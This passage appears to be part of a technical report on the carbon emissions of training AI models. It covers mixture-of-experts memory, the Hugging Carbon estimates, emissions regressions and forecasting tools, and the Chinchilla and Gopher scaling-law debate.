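Every expert must be in memory, whether or not the current token uses it. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) puts DeepSeek-V3's parameters at about 1,250 GB in 16-bit form, enough to fill about 16 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The 37 billion active parameters alone would fit on one GPU.

The extra memory need not raise the embodied emissions of a large training run. Embodied emissions depend on chip-hours, so extra memory adds to them only if it forces a developer to use more chips than the computation can keep busy. This is more likely on a small cluster, or when running the finished model for a few users. DeepSeek used 2,048 GPUs, far more than it needed to hold the parameters, to finish pre-training in under two months.

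Memory limits can also change which model is best. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts for models that must run on a single 80 GB GPU. The best number is 16 for a training budget of 10²² FLOP, 8 for 10²³ and 1 (a dense model) for 10²⁴. With a large enough budget, it is better for every token to use all the parameters that fit in memory. On a server with eight such GPUs, 16 experts are still best at 10²⁴ FLOP.

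At smaller budgets, a mixture of experts can outperform a dense model even without extra memory. The same researchers trained dense, 2-expert and 4-expert models, each with 1.1 billion total parameters and the same amount of compute. The models with experts had fewer active parameters, so they could train on more tokens, and they reached a lower loss than the dense model.

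## Thousands of Hugging Face models: predicting emissions from published figures

The measured training runs so far come from a handful of developers. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts more than two million models, about 1.7 million of them public, offers a much larger sample. In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang and colleagues estimated the emissions from training 5,227 of these models, all those with at least 5,000 downloads in August 2025, excluding copies. They put the total at about 60,000 tCO2e, give or take 24,000. Language models account for about 36,000 tCO2e, and image and multimodal models for most of the rest.

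### What developers disclose

A model's page on Hugging Face has an optional field for training emissions in grams. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, its automated training service, AutoTrain, fills in the field, and other developers can enter a figure from tracking software. *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2023) found figures for 1,417 of 170,464 models, or 0.8%, and over 90% of those figures came from AutoTrain. By August 2025, the share of models with a figure had fallen to about 0.1%.

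Developers of popular models disclose only a little more. The table shows how many of the 5,227 models have each kind of information in their model pages, files or technical reports.

| Information | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU type | 955 | 18.3% |
| Number of chips | 414 | 7.9% |
| Training emissions | 292 | 5.6% |
| Training time | 179 | 3.4% |
| Training location | 54 | 1.0% |
| Electricity use | 15 | 0.3% |
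| Carbon intensity of the grid | 5 | 0.1% |

Some of the disclosed figures are plainly wrong. Wang and colleagues rejected 46 of 338 emissions figures, including 0.04 grams for a text classifier, which is about what one second of GPU time would emit. At the other extreme, the page for a 7-billion-parameter model listed 5,380 tons, almost ten times the estimate for GPT-3, although the model used about a hundredth of the compute.

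Castaño and colleagues cleaned their data by hand, which left about 50 models. Across these models, the logarithm of emissions had a correlation of about 0.56 with the logarithm of model size, and about the same with the logarithm of dataset size. Either one alone therefore accounts for roughly 31% (0.56²) of the variation in the logarithm of emissions. The researchers found no correlation between emissions and model performance.

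### Filling the gaps

Wang and colleagues sorted the models into three tiers by how much their developers disclosed. The repository counts below add up to 6,638 because they include the copies.

| Tier | Information available | Repositories | Share of emissions | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emissions, or detailed figures on hardware, running time or compute | 742 | 33% | 10% |
| 2 | Enough to calculate compute, but not the hardware or running time | 2,623 | 60% | 55% |
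| 3 | The number of parameters at most | 3,273 | 7% | 120% |

The researchers got the uncertainty of 24,000 tons by averaging the tiers' expected errors, weighted by each tier's share of emissions. The average is 45%, or 27,000 tons, which they round down to 40%. This method treats all the errors as if they were in the same direction. Independent errors in thousands of models would largely cancel out, but a wrong assumption about something like chip efficiency would affect most models at once.

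A few very large models dominate the total. The researchers estimate that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B alone emitted 8,176 tons, about a seventh of the emissions from all 5,227 models. Further training of existing models accounts for only about 4,000 tons.

Annual emissions rose from about 450 to over 40,000 tCO2e in five years. The researchers project a much slower rise to 94,000 tCO2e in 2035, 2.4 times the 2024 level. They cite an International Energy Agency forecast in which AI data centres' share of world electricity grows by the same factor, so their projection seems to follow that forecast and not any trend in model size or data.

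### Two regressions

To estimate emissions for models with missing information, Wang and colleagues fitted two formulas. The first uses training compute, C:

**emissions = constant × C^0.83 × (carbon intensity)^0.85 × chip factor**

The second uses only the number of parameters, N:

**emissions = constant × N^1.45 × (carbon intensity)^0.34 × model-type factor**

The full results are below, with standard errors in brackets. Logarithms are natural, emissions are in tons, compute is in FLOP and carbon intensity is in kg/kWh.

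| | Compute formula | Parameter formula |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −39.252 (1.685) | −32.127 (1.139) |
| Log of compute | 0.829 (0.034) | – |
| Log of parameters | – | 1.451 (0.054) |
| Log of carbon intensity | 0.847 (0.362) | 0.343 (0.250) |
| H100 or H800 chips | −0.827 (0.331) | – |
| Chips other than A100, A800, H100 and H800 | 0.629 (0.389) | – |
| Instruction-tuned model | – | −1.001 (0.297) |

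The elasticity of emissions with respect to compute is 0.83, so ten times the compute is associated with 6.7 times the emissions, or a third less per operation. For the same compute and grid, H100-type chips emit 56% less than A100-type chips. Models with ten times the parameters have 28 times the emissions. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, emit 63% less than other models of the same size.

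With these coefficients, the two formulas perform differently on models from earlier sections. The predictions use a carbon intensity of 0.385 kg/kWh for Meta's models and the published values for the other two.

| Model | Reported (tCO2e) | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 31 | 40 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 291 | 272 | 44 |
| BLOOM | 25 | 28 | 87 |
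| GPT-3 | 552 | 250 | 170 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 8,930 | 2,700 | 560 |

The compute formula predicts emissions well for the first three models, though they were probably in the data used to fit it. For Llama 3.1 405B, it predicts less than a third of the reported emissions. An elasticity below 1 implies that emissions per operation keep falling as training runs grow, but the measured runs of Olmo 3 suggest that they level off. The parameter formula is off by a factor of 20 for the smallest model, which Meta trained on far more text than was usual for its size.

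### How much of the 0.83 is a finding?

Many of the emissions values used to fit the compute formula were estimated rather than measured. Where a developer reported training hours, Wang and colleagues multiplied them by an assumed power for the chip. Where the hours were missing, they calculated them from compute, using a fixed speed for each type of chip. For those models, emissions are proportional to compute by construction, so a regression on them alone would give an elasticity of 1.

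The difference between chips also results partly from the researchers' assumptions. They assume that an A100 draws 400 W at 35% of its peak speed and an H100 draws 600 W at 45%. These figures alone would make the H100 use 63% less energy per operation, close to the 56% in the regression.

The elasticity with respect to carbon intensity should be exactly 1, because emissions are energy multiplied by carbon intensity. The estimate of 0.85 is consistent with that, given its large standard error. The compute estimate is five standard errors below 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

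One possible reason is that small jobs waste more energy, as the smallest OLMo models did. Errors in the compute figures would also flatten the slope wherever emissions were estimated from something else, such as disclosed hours. These errors alone could lower a true elasticity of 1 to 0.83 if their variance were about a fifth of the true variance in compute. Errors that large are possible when the number of training tokens is a guess, but the study does not separate the two effects.

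### Why parameters have an elasticity above 1

The elasticity for parameters would be about 1 if every developer used the same number of tokens, as in the Llama 2 family, and 2 if tokens grew in proportion to parameters. The estimate of 1.45 suggests that developers train larger models on more data, but that the amount of data grows more slowly than the number of parameters.

Dividing 1.45 by 0.83 gives 1.75, so compute would grow as N^1.75 and training tokens as N^0.75, or about 70% more tokens for a model twice as large. This estimate is rough because the two regressions control for different things and the parameter formula ignores chip type, even though developers may train large models on newer chips. If emissions were proportional to compute, tokens would grow only as N^0.45, or 37% more for a model twice as large.

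The parameter elasticity therefore reflects developers' choices, not the effect of enlarging a model while keeping its data the same. Using 1.45 to predict the effect of doubling N at a fixed D would give a 2.7-fold rise in emissions, but measured runs suggest that they would roughly double.

### A misprinted unit

*Hugging Carbon* also gives average emissions per unit of compute, which it calls AI training carbon intensity. The value for language models is 0.13 tCO2e per EFLOP. If an EFLOP has its usual meaning of 10¹⁸ operations, GPT-3, which took 3.14 × 10²³ operations to train, would have emitted about 41,000 tons, far more than the 552 tons the paper cites.

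The unit is probably 10²¹ FLOP. The average would then be 0.13 kg per 10¹⁸ FLOP, within the range of 0.07 to 1.76 kg for the five large models compared earlier. The researchers' own estimate for Llama 3.1 405B works out to 0.22 kg per 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Comparisons between groups of models don't depend on the unit. Fine-tuned models average 0.23, compared with 0.14 for models trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning being done on smaller, less efficient systems.

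### How large the prediction errors are

To test their formulas, Wang and colleagues took models with good information, hid some of it, and predicted the emissions from what was left. They measured relative error, which is the difference between the prediction and the reference value, divided by the reference value.

| Information kept | Models | Median relative error | 90% of errors below |
|---|---|---|---|
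| Compute | 312 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Parameters only | 123 | 0.99 | 1.92 |

Predicting zero for every model would give a relative error of 1.00, so a median of 0.99 from parameters alone is very poor. The researchers describe the 90% figures as errors within about 1.2 and 2 times, but a relative error of 1.20 can mean a prediction 2.2 times the actual value, and a prediction one-hundredth of the actual value has a relative error of only 0.99. The researchers also tested the formulas on models from the same group they used for calibration, so errors for new models could be larger.

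The full method, which uses whatever information is available, matches the 292 disclosed emissions figures more closely. After removing the most extreme errors, the median error was 0.32, and 74% of estimates were within a factor of two. Some of the disclosed figures, such as Llama 2's, were calculated by multiplying hours by rated power, so agreement with them does not show that either number matches measured electricity use.

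Wang and colleagues also estimate that 66% of the uncertainty comes from unknown compute, 27% from hardware and data-centre efficiency, and 7% from the grid. These shares follow almost directly from the errors they assumed, which were 30%, 20% and 10% respectively. Variance depends on the square of an error, and the squares of those three numbers make up 64%, 29% and 7% of their total.

An assumed error of 10% in the grid's carbon intensity is hard to defend when only 1% of developers say where they trained their models. The carbon intensity of the grids used to train GPT-3 and BLOOM differed by a factor of 7.5. Raising the assumed grid error to 50%, with the other two assumed errors unchanged, would raise the grid's share of the variance to about two thirds.

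Measuring power use can reduce the hardware error. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined power readings from an eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark data from training on one or more servers. Even demanding jobs averaged no more than 76% of the server's rated 10.2 kW. Estimates based on rated power were off by 27% to 37%, versus 11.4% for a formula that predicts power from the rate of computation.

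That 76% limit is about 7.8 kW, or 970 W per GPU including its share of the power used by the rest of the server. Wang and colleagues' assumptions give about 6.1 kW for the same kind of server, which may be too low for intensive training. The factor of 1.74 that Morrison and colleagues applied to Olmo 3 gives 8.6 to 9.0 kW, which may be too high.

### Forecasting emissions before training

A developer planning a training run already knows the model size N and dataset size D, and so can estimate compute with much less uncertainty than an outsider can. The difficulty is predicting how fast the chips will run and how much power they will draw. Several tools attempt this.

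LLMCarbon, by Faiz and colleagues, needs the number of parameters (N) and tokens (D), the type and number of chips, their power, the PUE and the carbon intensity. It can also calculate the parameter count from a model's design. It calculates compute as 6ND, chooses how to divide the work among the chips, and predicts utilisation with a curve fitted to earlier training runs. For a mixture-of-experts model, it assumes about 80% of the efficiency of the corresponding dense model.

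Faiz and colleagues tested LLMCarbon on T5, GPT-3, GShard, Switch Transformer and Meta's XLM, and reported errors of at most 8.2%. But the chip speeds and power used in the test came from the same publications as the emissions figures it was checked against. For GPT-3, combining 6ND with the published speed, power, PUE and carbon intensity gives 553.87 tCO2e, exactly LLMCarbon's prediction.

The reported errors for GPT-3 (0.32%), GShard (3.8%) and Switch Transformer (8.2%) equal the gaps between 6ND and the published compute. The test therefore confirms the 6ND formula for these models but provides little evidence about forecasting. Before training, a developer would have had to guess the utilisation. The paper gives 47% as the best achievable utilisation for GPT-3, but OpenAI's chips reached 19.7%. Assuming 47% at the same power would have given a forecast of about 230 tCO2e.

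Yu and colleagues designed OpenCarbonEval to need less information: compute (from parameters and data), the type of chip and the carbon intensity. It models a chip's speed after time t as ln(1 + αt), where α is a constant for each type of chip, fitted to a database of past training runs from the research group Epoch AI. The tool adds up this speed over time until the total reaches the required compute, which gives the chip-hours. It then multiplies the chip-hours by the chip's rated power and the carbon intensity to estimate emissions.

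The fitted values of α for the A100 range from 10²⁰ to 10⁵⁰, but because of the logarithm, this changes the predicted speed by only about a factor of two. Over a long run, the formula gives a nearly constant speed for each chip.

Yu and colleagues tested both tools on four language models and two image models. OpenCarbonEval's errors ranged from −15.4% to +7.8%, while LLMCarbon's ranged from −92.6% to +114.5%. LLMCarbon did far worse here than in its own test because it had to predict the chips' speed.

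OpenCarbonEval's results are better, but they warrant caution. Where developers did not report emissions, Yu and colleagues calculated the "actual" value by multiplying chip-hours by power and carbon intensity, the same formula the tool uses. For those models, the test checks only the prediction of chip-hours.

The predictions for BLOOM and GLM-130B are also hard to reconcile with the method. Both models were trained on A100s with similar amounts of compute, so a single α should give them nearly the same energy per operation. But dividing the predicted emissions by carbon intensity and compute gives 53% more energy per operation for GLM-130B. Some other input, or a different α for each model, must have affected the results.

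A newer tool, the Probabilistic Carbon Accounting Model (PCAM), estimates a range of emissions instead of a single number. In *Unveiling the Uncertainty in Embodied and Operational Carbon of Large AI Models*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) collected data on processors, memory and storage from various sources and used it to build a probability distribution for each of the model's inputs.

| Tool | Main inputs | Test | Largest error |
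|---|---|---|---|
| LLMCarbon | Parameters, tokens, chips and their number, power, PUE, carbon intensity | Five language models, with published chip speeds | 8.2% |
| LLMCarbon, tested by Yu and colleagues | The same, with predicted chip speeds | Four language models and two image models | 114.5% |
| OpenCarbonEval | Parameters, data, chip type, carbon intensity | The same six models | 15.4% |
| PCAM | Probability distributions for processors, memory and storage | Comparison with LLMCarbon on large AI models | 7.44% |

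In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, LLMCarbon's errors reached 108.51%. PCAM had the smallest maximum error in the table, at 7.44%, but that figure measures the accuracy of single predictions. A tool that predicts ranges also needs a test of how often the true emissions fall inside them. For example, a 90% range should contain the measured emissions of about nine in ten training runs. Checking this would take many more metered runs than developers have published.

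## Gopher and Chinchilla: two splits of a similar compute budget

Doubling either the parameters (N) or the training tokens (D) raises emissions by roughly the same amount, but the resulting models can differ a great deal. The AI laboratory DeepMind showed this with two training runs. Its Gopher model has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its Chinchilla model used a similar amount of compute but has a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times as many tokens. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on almost every test.

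### Why early large models trained on so little text

The sizes of GPT-3 and several later models owe much to the 2020 scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. Their experiments covered models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. (The parameter counts leave out embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers.) When only one of the two quantities limited the model, the loss L followed a power law:

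**L ∝ N^−0.076 and L ∝ D^−0.095**

Doubling the data therefore lowers the loss by about 6%, slightly more than doubling the parameters does. But these laws describe models that train for as long as is useful, and a fixed compute budget rules that out. In the training curves, the loss fell fast at first and then levelled off near a floor set by the model's size. Extra compute did more good in a larger model than in a longer run. The best split of a compute budget C came out as:

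**N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27**

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as many tokens.

Extrapolated to Gopher's budget, their formula gives a model of roughly 500 to 800 billion parameters, depending on the batch size, and fewer than 200 billion tokens, which is less than half a token per parameter. Developers chose a somewhat less extreme split, but they kept enlarging their models while training on about 300 billion tokens. The counts in the table come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced Chinchilla.

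| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

(This token count for LaMDA looks too low. Google's own compute figure implies about 430 billion tokens, or 3 per parameter.)

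Kaplan and colleagues also noted in 2020 that if the data grows as slowly as C^0.27, the predicted loss eventually drops below what so little text should allow. They expected their laws to break down by about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, though they thought this figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. Gopher used about two thirds of that much compute.

### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They suspected a flaw in how the earlier experiments had handled the learning rate, which sets how large a correction the software makes at each update. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had planned every run for about 130 billion tokens and read off the loss along the way. At 10 billion tokens the learning rate was still high, so the loss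 was worse than in a run planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run and estimated the best split in three ways:

- **Training curves.** They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each and picked out the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute.
- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes with each. Plotted against model size, the losses for one budget form a valley. The bottom of a parabola fitted to it gives the best size.
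- **A formula for the loss.** They fitted one equation in N and D to the final losses of all the runs and calculated the best split from it.

In the first two analyses, the best model size grew as C^0.50 and C^0.49, so N and D should grow almost equally. With four times the compute, a model should have about twice the parameters and train on about twice the tokens. The formula gave C^0.46, a small difference that leads to very different recommendations for large models. The table shows the optimal tokens per parameter by each method.

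| Model size | Training curves | Fixed budgets | Loss formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from the first two columns. By this rule, Megatron-Turing NLG would have needed about 11 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as it was trained on.

Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a small direct test of the earlier advice. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the 2020 formula gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the training-curve method gives 2.86 billion. They trained models of about those two sizes with the same compute, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

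### Chinchilla against Gopher

According to the three methods, the best model size for Gopher's compute budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose 70 billion for Chinchilla. In the table, MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-bench is a collection of varied tasks, of which DeepMind used 62.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
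| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute, 6ND (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| Reading comprehension (RACE-h) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions, five examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On BIG-bench, it did worse on four of the 62 tasks.

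Besides changing the split, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a better optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into corrections), kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and altered the tokenizer and the mix of text. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimiser and the more precise copy clearly lowered the loss by themselves. More training text also raises the chance that some test questions were in it. The 10²¹ FLOP experiment is therefore cleaner evidence about the split, though at a far smaller scale. Hoffmann and colleagues could compare only two runs at full size, Chinchilla and Gopher.

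The two budgets were also only roughly equal. By the 6ND estimate, Chinchilla took 17% more compute than Gopher. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 325 billion training tokens for Gopher and 1.34 trillion for Chinchilla, and with those counts the difference is 3%. A summary by Google DeepMind (2022) gives 1.3 trillion for Chinchilla.

### Emissions of the two runs

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) gives enough detail to reconstruct Gopher's emissions. DeepMind ran 4,096 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 920 hours in a data centre in Georgia, at an estimated 283 W per chip. That comes to 1,066 MWh, or 1,152 MWh with a PUE of 1.08, which at 0.33 kg CO2e/kWh produces 380 tCO2e. The comparison table in *BLOOM* lists the values before PUE, 1,066 MWh and 352 tons. Gopher used about 2.3 kWh per 10¹⁸ FLOP, close to the 2.1 for Google's T5 and Meena.

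If Chinchilla had used the same energy per operation as Gopher and trained on the same grid, it would have emitted about 440 tCO2e, or 380 tCO2e if the two compute budgets were equal. The energy per operation may have differed, because a model's shape affects how well it uses the chips.

Gopher's parameters and optimiser data took up 2.5 TiB of memory, so the chips spent 17% of their time recomputing intermediate results and 9% idle in pipeline gaps. Chinchilla needed a little over a third of that memory, even with a more precise copy of its parameters, and may have avoided much of this waste. But it processed 4.7 times as many tokens, each with about half as much attention arithmetic as Gopher's. Scaling up Gopher's timings suggests that the extra attention and matrix arithmetic would add about 20% to the chip time, while avoiding all the recomputation and pipeline gaps would save up to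 26%. Some of Chinchilla's training may also have run on the newer TPU v4, since Hoffmann and colleagues mention both it and TPU v3.

Chinchilla's training therefore probably emitted about as much carbon as Gopher's, unless much of it ran on newer chips or a cleaner grid. The better split between model size and data produced a more capable model for similar emissions. It lowers emissions only if a developer sets a target capability and uses just enough compute to reach it, instead of using the whole budget.

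### The loss formula and the optimal split

The equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is:

**L = L0 + A/N^α + B/D^β**

L0 is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to limited training data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments.

To find the best split of a compute budget C, set 6ND = C, so that D = C/(6N), and substitute this into the equation. Only N is left to choose:

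**L = L0 + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β**

Enlarging the model shrinks the size term but increases the data term, because fewer tokens fit in the budget. At the minimum, a small change in N makes no difference to the loss, so the derivative with respect to N is zero. This gives the condition:

**α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β**

At the best split, a 1% increase in N lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in D. If α and β are nearly equal, the size term and the data term should be nearly equal too. Solving for N and D gives:

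**N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))**

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The optimal number of tokens per parameter is D/N, which is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)). With α equal to β, the ratio is the same at every budget. If α is larger, as in the original fit, it rises with the budget.

### The faulty fit

The loss formula implies that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 60 tokens per parameter, three times as many as DeepMind used. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) explains why. The team did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart in the original paper. Each point's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. This gave them data on 245 runs, from which they dropped five outliers with extremely few tokens per parameter.

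The published equation fitted these points badly. Its uncertainty range for the exponent of N, 0.454 to 0.455, was also implausibly narrow, because such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

There were two causes. First, fitting software adjusts the constants step by step to reduce the mismatch between the formula and the data. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged this mismatch over the runs instead of summing it, and the result was so small that the software stopped too early. One of the lead researchers has confirmed this. Second, they rounded the constants for publication. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

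The table compares the original, unrounded constants with those from the refit. The last three rows apply each set to a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, which Hoffmann and colleagues use for Gopher.

| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best number of parameters | 40 billion | 72 billion |
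| Best number of tokens | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 59 | 18 |

With the refitted constants, the formula agrees with the other two methods and with Chinchilla's design. But the calculation is very sensitive to rounding. With the original constants, rounding α and β to two decimals, as published, raises the ratio from 59 to 93. The refit is also uncertain, particularly for B, whose standard error is more than half its value.

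According to the refit, Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Its predicted loss above L0 is 0.182, of which 0.132 comes from limited data and 0.050 from limited size. For Chinchilla, the total is 0.157, with 0.075 from limited data and 0.081 from limited size. By the same formula, an optimally split model would match Gopher's loss with about half the compute, and so about half the emissions.

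### Why the 2020 advice was different

The corrected fit does not explain why Kaplan and colleagues reached such different conclusions. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2020 experiment, then changed one part at a time. They did over 900 training runs on models with 5 to 901 million parameters. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate.

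| Experiment | Exponent of N | Optimal tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Setup of 2020 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each model size | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

(The exponent of 0.73 from 2020 includes a correction for batch size. The uncorrected value was 0.88, close to the 0.84 in the first row.)

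A transformer's last layer calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues did not count this layer's operations when they measured compute. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but it leaves out about 90% of the operations for the smallest models in the replication. Very small models therefore appeared to need much less compute than they did, which exaggerated how fast the best model size grows with the compute budget.

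Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 runs, it always lasted 1.57 billion tokens. At small compute budgets, that was at least as long as the best full run should have been, so small models needed extra tokens just to finish warmup. Porian and colleagues instead warmed up each model for as many tokens as it had parameters.

The batch size had a similar effect. Each update used about half a million tokens, so the best runs at small budgets lasted only a few hundred updates. With smaller batches and suitable learning rates for the small models, the exponent fell to 0.50.

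The learning-rate decay that Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected lowers the loss but has little effect on the best split. Matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final experiment reached 0.50 with no decay.

All three problems are worst in small models. They inflated the number of tokens that small runs needed, so data seemed to become less important as budgets grew. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute, the corrected results give a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's, even though the largest budget used for the fit was about 1/20,000 of Gopher's. Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour that ratio, but they checked for this and expect the effect to be small.

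### Does better data change the split?

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget analysis on two other datasets. The exponent of N was 0.50 for C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 for code from GitHub. They concluded that the result does not depend on the dataset, as long as the model trains on each text only once.

According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek also found, in its 2024 report on DeepSeek LLM, that N and D should grow roughly in proportion, but that higher-quality data calls for fewer tokens per parameter. A possible reason is that a model learns more from each token of good text, so extra compute is better used to train a larger model.

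The evidence for this is mixed. According to Porian and colleagues, DeepSeek measured an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, a set of web pages linked on Reddit, and attributed it to the dataset's quality. With that exponent, the best number of tokens per parameter would halve with every hundredfold increase in compute. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset. They suggest that DeepSeek's runs may have repeated the text, since the dataset has only about 30 billion tokens. Repeated text is less useful for training than new text, so repetition would also make larger models look better.

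Another Chinese project, MiniCPM, found that the best ratio of data to parameters was far higher than Chinchilla's, and attributed this to improvements in model design since 2022. Porian and colleagues included most of those improvements in their models and still got close to the Chinchilla result.

### Challenges since 2025

The parameter counts in the original Chinchilla data were also a problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the counts for DeepMind's 50 listed models from the published number and width of their layers. A standard formula gave a different count from the listed one for every model, by 7.4% on average and up to 15.2%. Assuming five tables of parameters in each attention block, instead of the usual four, reproduced the listed counts for 44 of the 50 models. DeepMind's models probably had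 a fifth table because their method of encoding word positions needs one.

The discrepancy hardly affects the result. With any of the three sets of counts, the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter and falls by only 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute. When Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately distorted the counts, multiplying them all by the same number changed the ratio but not its trend. Adding the same number to every count did change the trend, because it changes the counts of small models proportionally more. Leaving out the embeddings and the last layer has a similar effect, which fits the explanation of the 2020 results. This study supports the analysis of DeepMind's experiments, but it relies on the same runs and loss formula, so it cannot show whether the ratio holds for newer models and data.

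*Skaling* (2026) gives more reason to doubt the Chinchilla formula. It estimates the best ratio of tokens (D) to parameters (N) directly from how the loss changes with N and D, without assuming an equation for the loss. In two such estimates, the best ratio falls with compute (C) as C^−0.14 and C^−0.15, and the paper's own scaling law gives C^−0.11. Fitting the Chinchilla formula to the same data gives a nearly constant ratio.

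At a budget of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the largest in the data, the Chinchilla formula puts the optimum at about 380 tokens per parameter, or 94 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. The other methods put it at 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, or 290 to 410 billion parameters trained on 8 to 12 trillion tokens. By 6ND, all of these models would take the same compute to train.

The figure of 380 depends heavily on the experiments used to fit the constants, since the refit to DeepMind's data gives about 17 at the same budget. The falling ratio in *Skaling* implies 80 to 250 tokens per parameter at 10²⁰ FLOP, while Hoffmann and colleagues found about 20. Some of this gap must come from the data, tokenizer or training method. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at large budgets, which would make the ratio rise rather than fall.

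*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) adds the batch size and the number of updates to the formula. The best model size predicted by this extended law matches that of a Chinchilla formula fitted to the same runs, but only over a narrow range of budgets. The researchers consider this a weakness of their law and do not recommend using the law to choose the split.

The fixed-budget method avoids the loss formula, but it has also been criticized. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), on the difficulty of estimating scaling laws, cites a paper by Czech and colleagues from the same year about systematic biases in the fitted parabolas. One such bias arises because a parabola is symmetrical, while the loss formula gives a curve that is steeper on one side unless α and β are equal. The parabola's lowest point can therefore be slightly off. The refitted α and β are so close that this error should be small for DeepMind's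 data.

### What the rule of 20 is good for

For a dense model trained on new text with a budget near Gopher's, about 20 tokens per parameter is still the best-supported split. Estimates from the training curves, the fixed budgets, the corrected loss formula and the independent experiments of Porian and colleagues all fall between 14 and 25. But the dense-model estimates of Ludziejewski and colleagues and of Tian and colleagues differ nearly fourfold, which suggests that other datasets and training methods can move the optimum. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a reasonable range is 17 to 40 tokens per parameter, though this is an extrapolation.

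The rule also doesn't account for the cost of running the model after training. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, developers often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because it is cheaper to run afterwards. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

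## The carbon cost of one target loss at different model sizes

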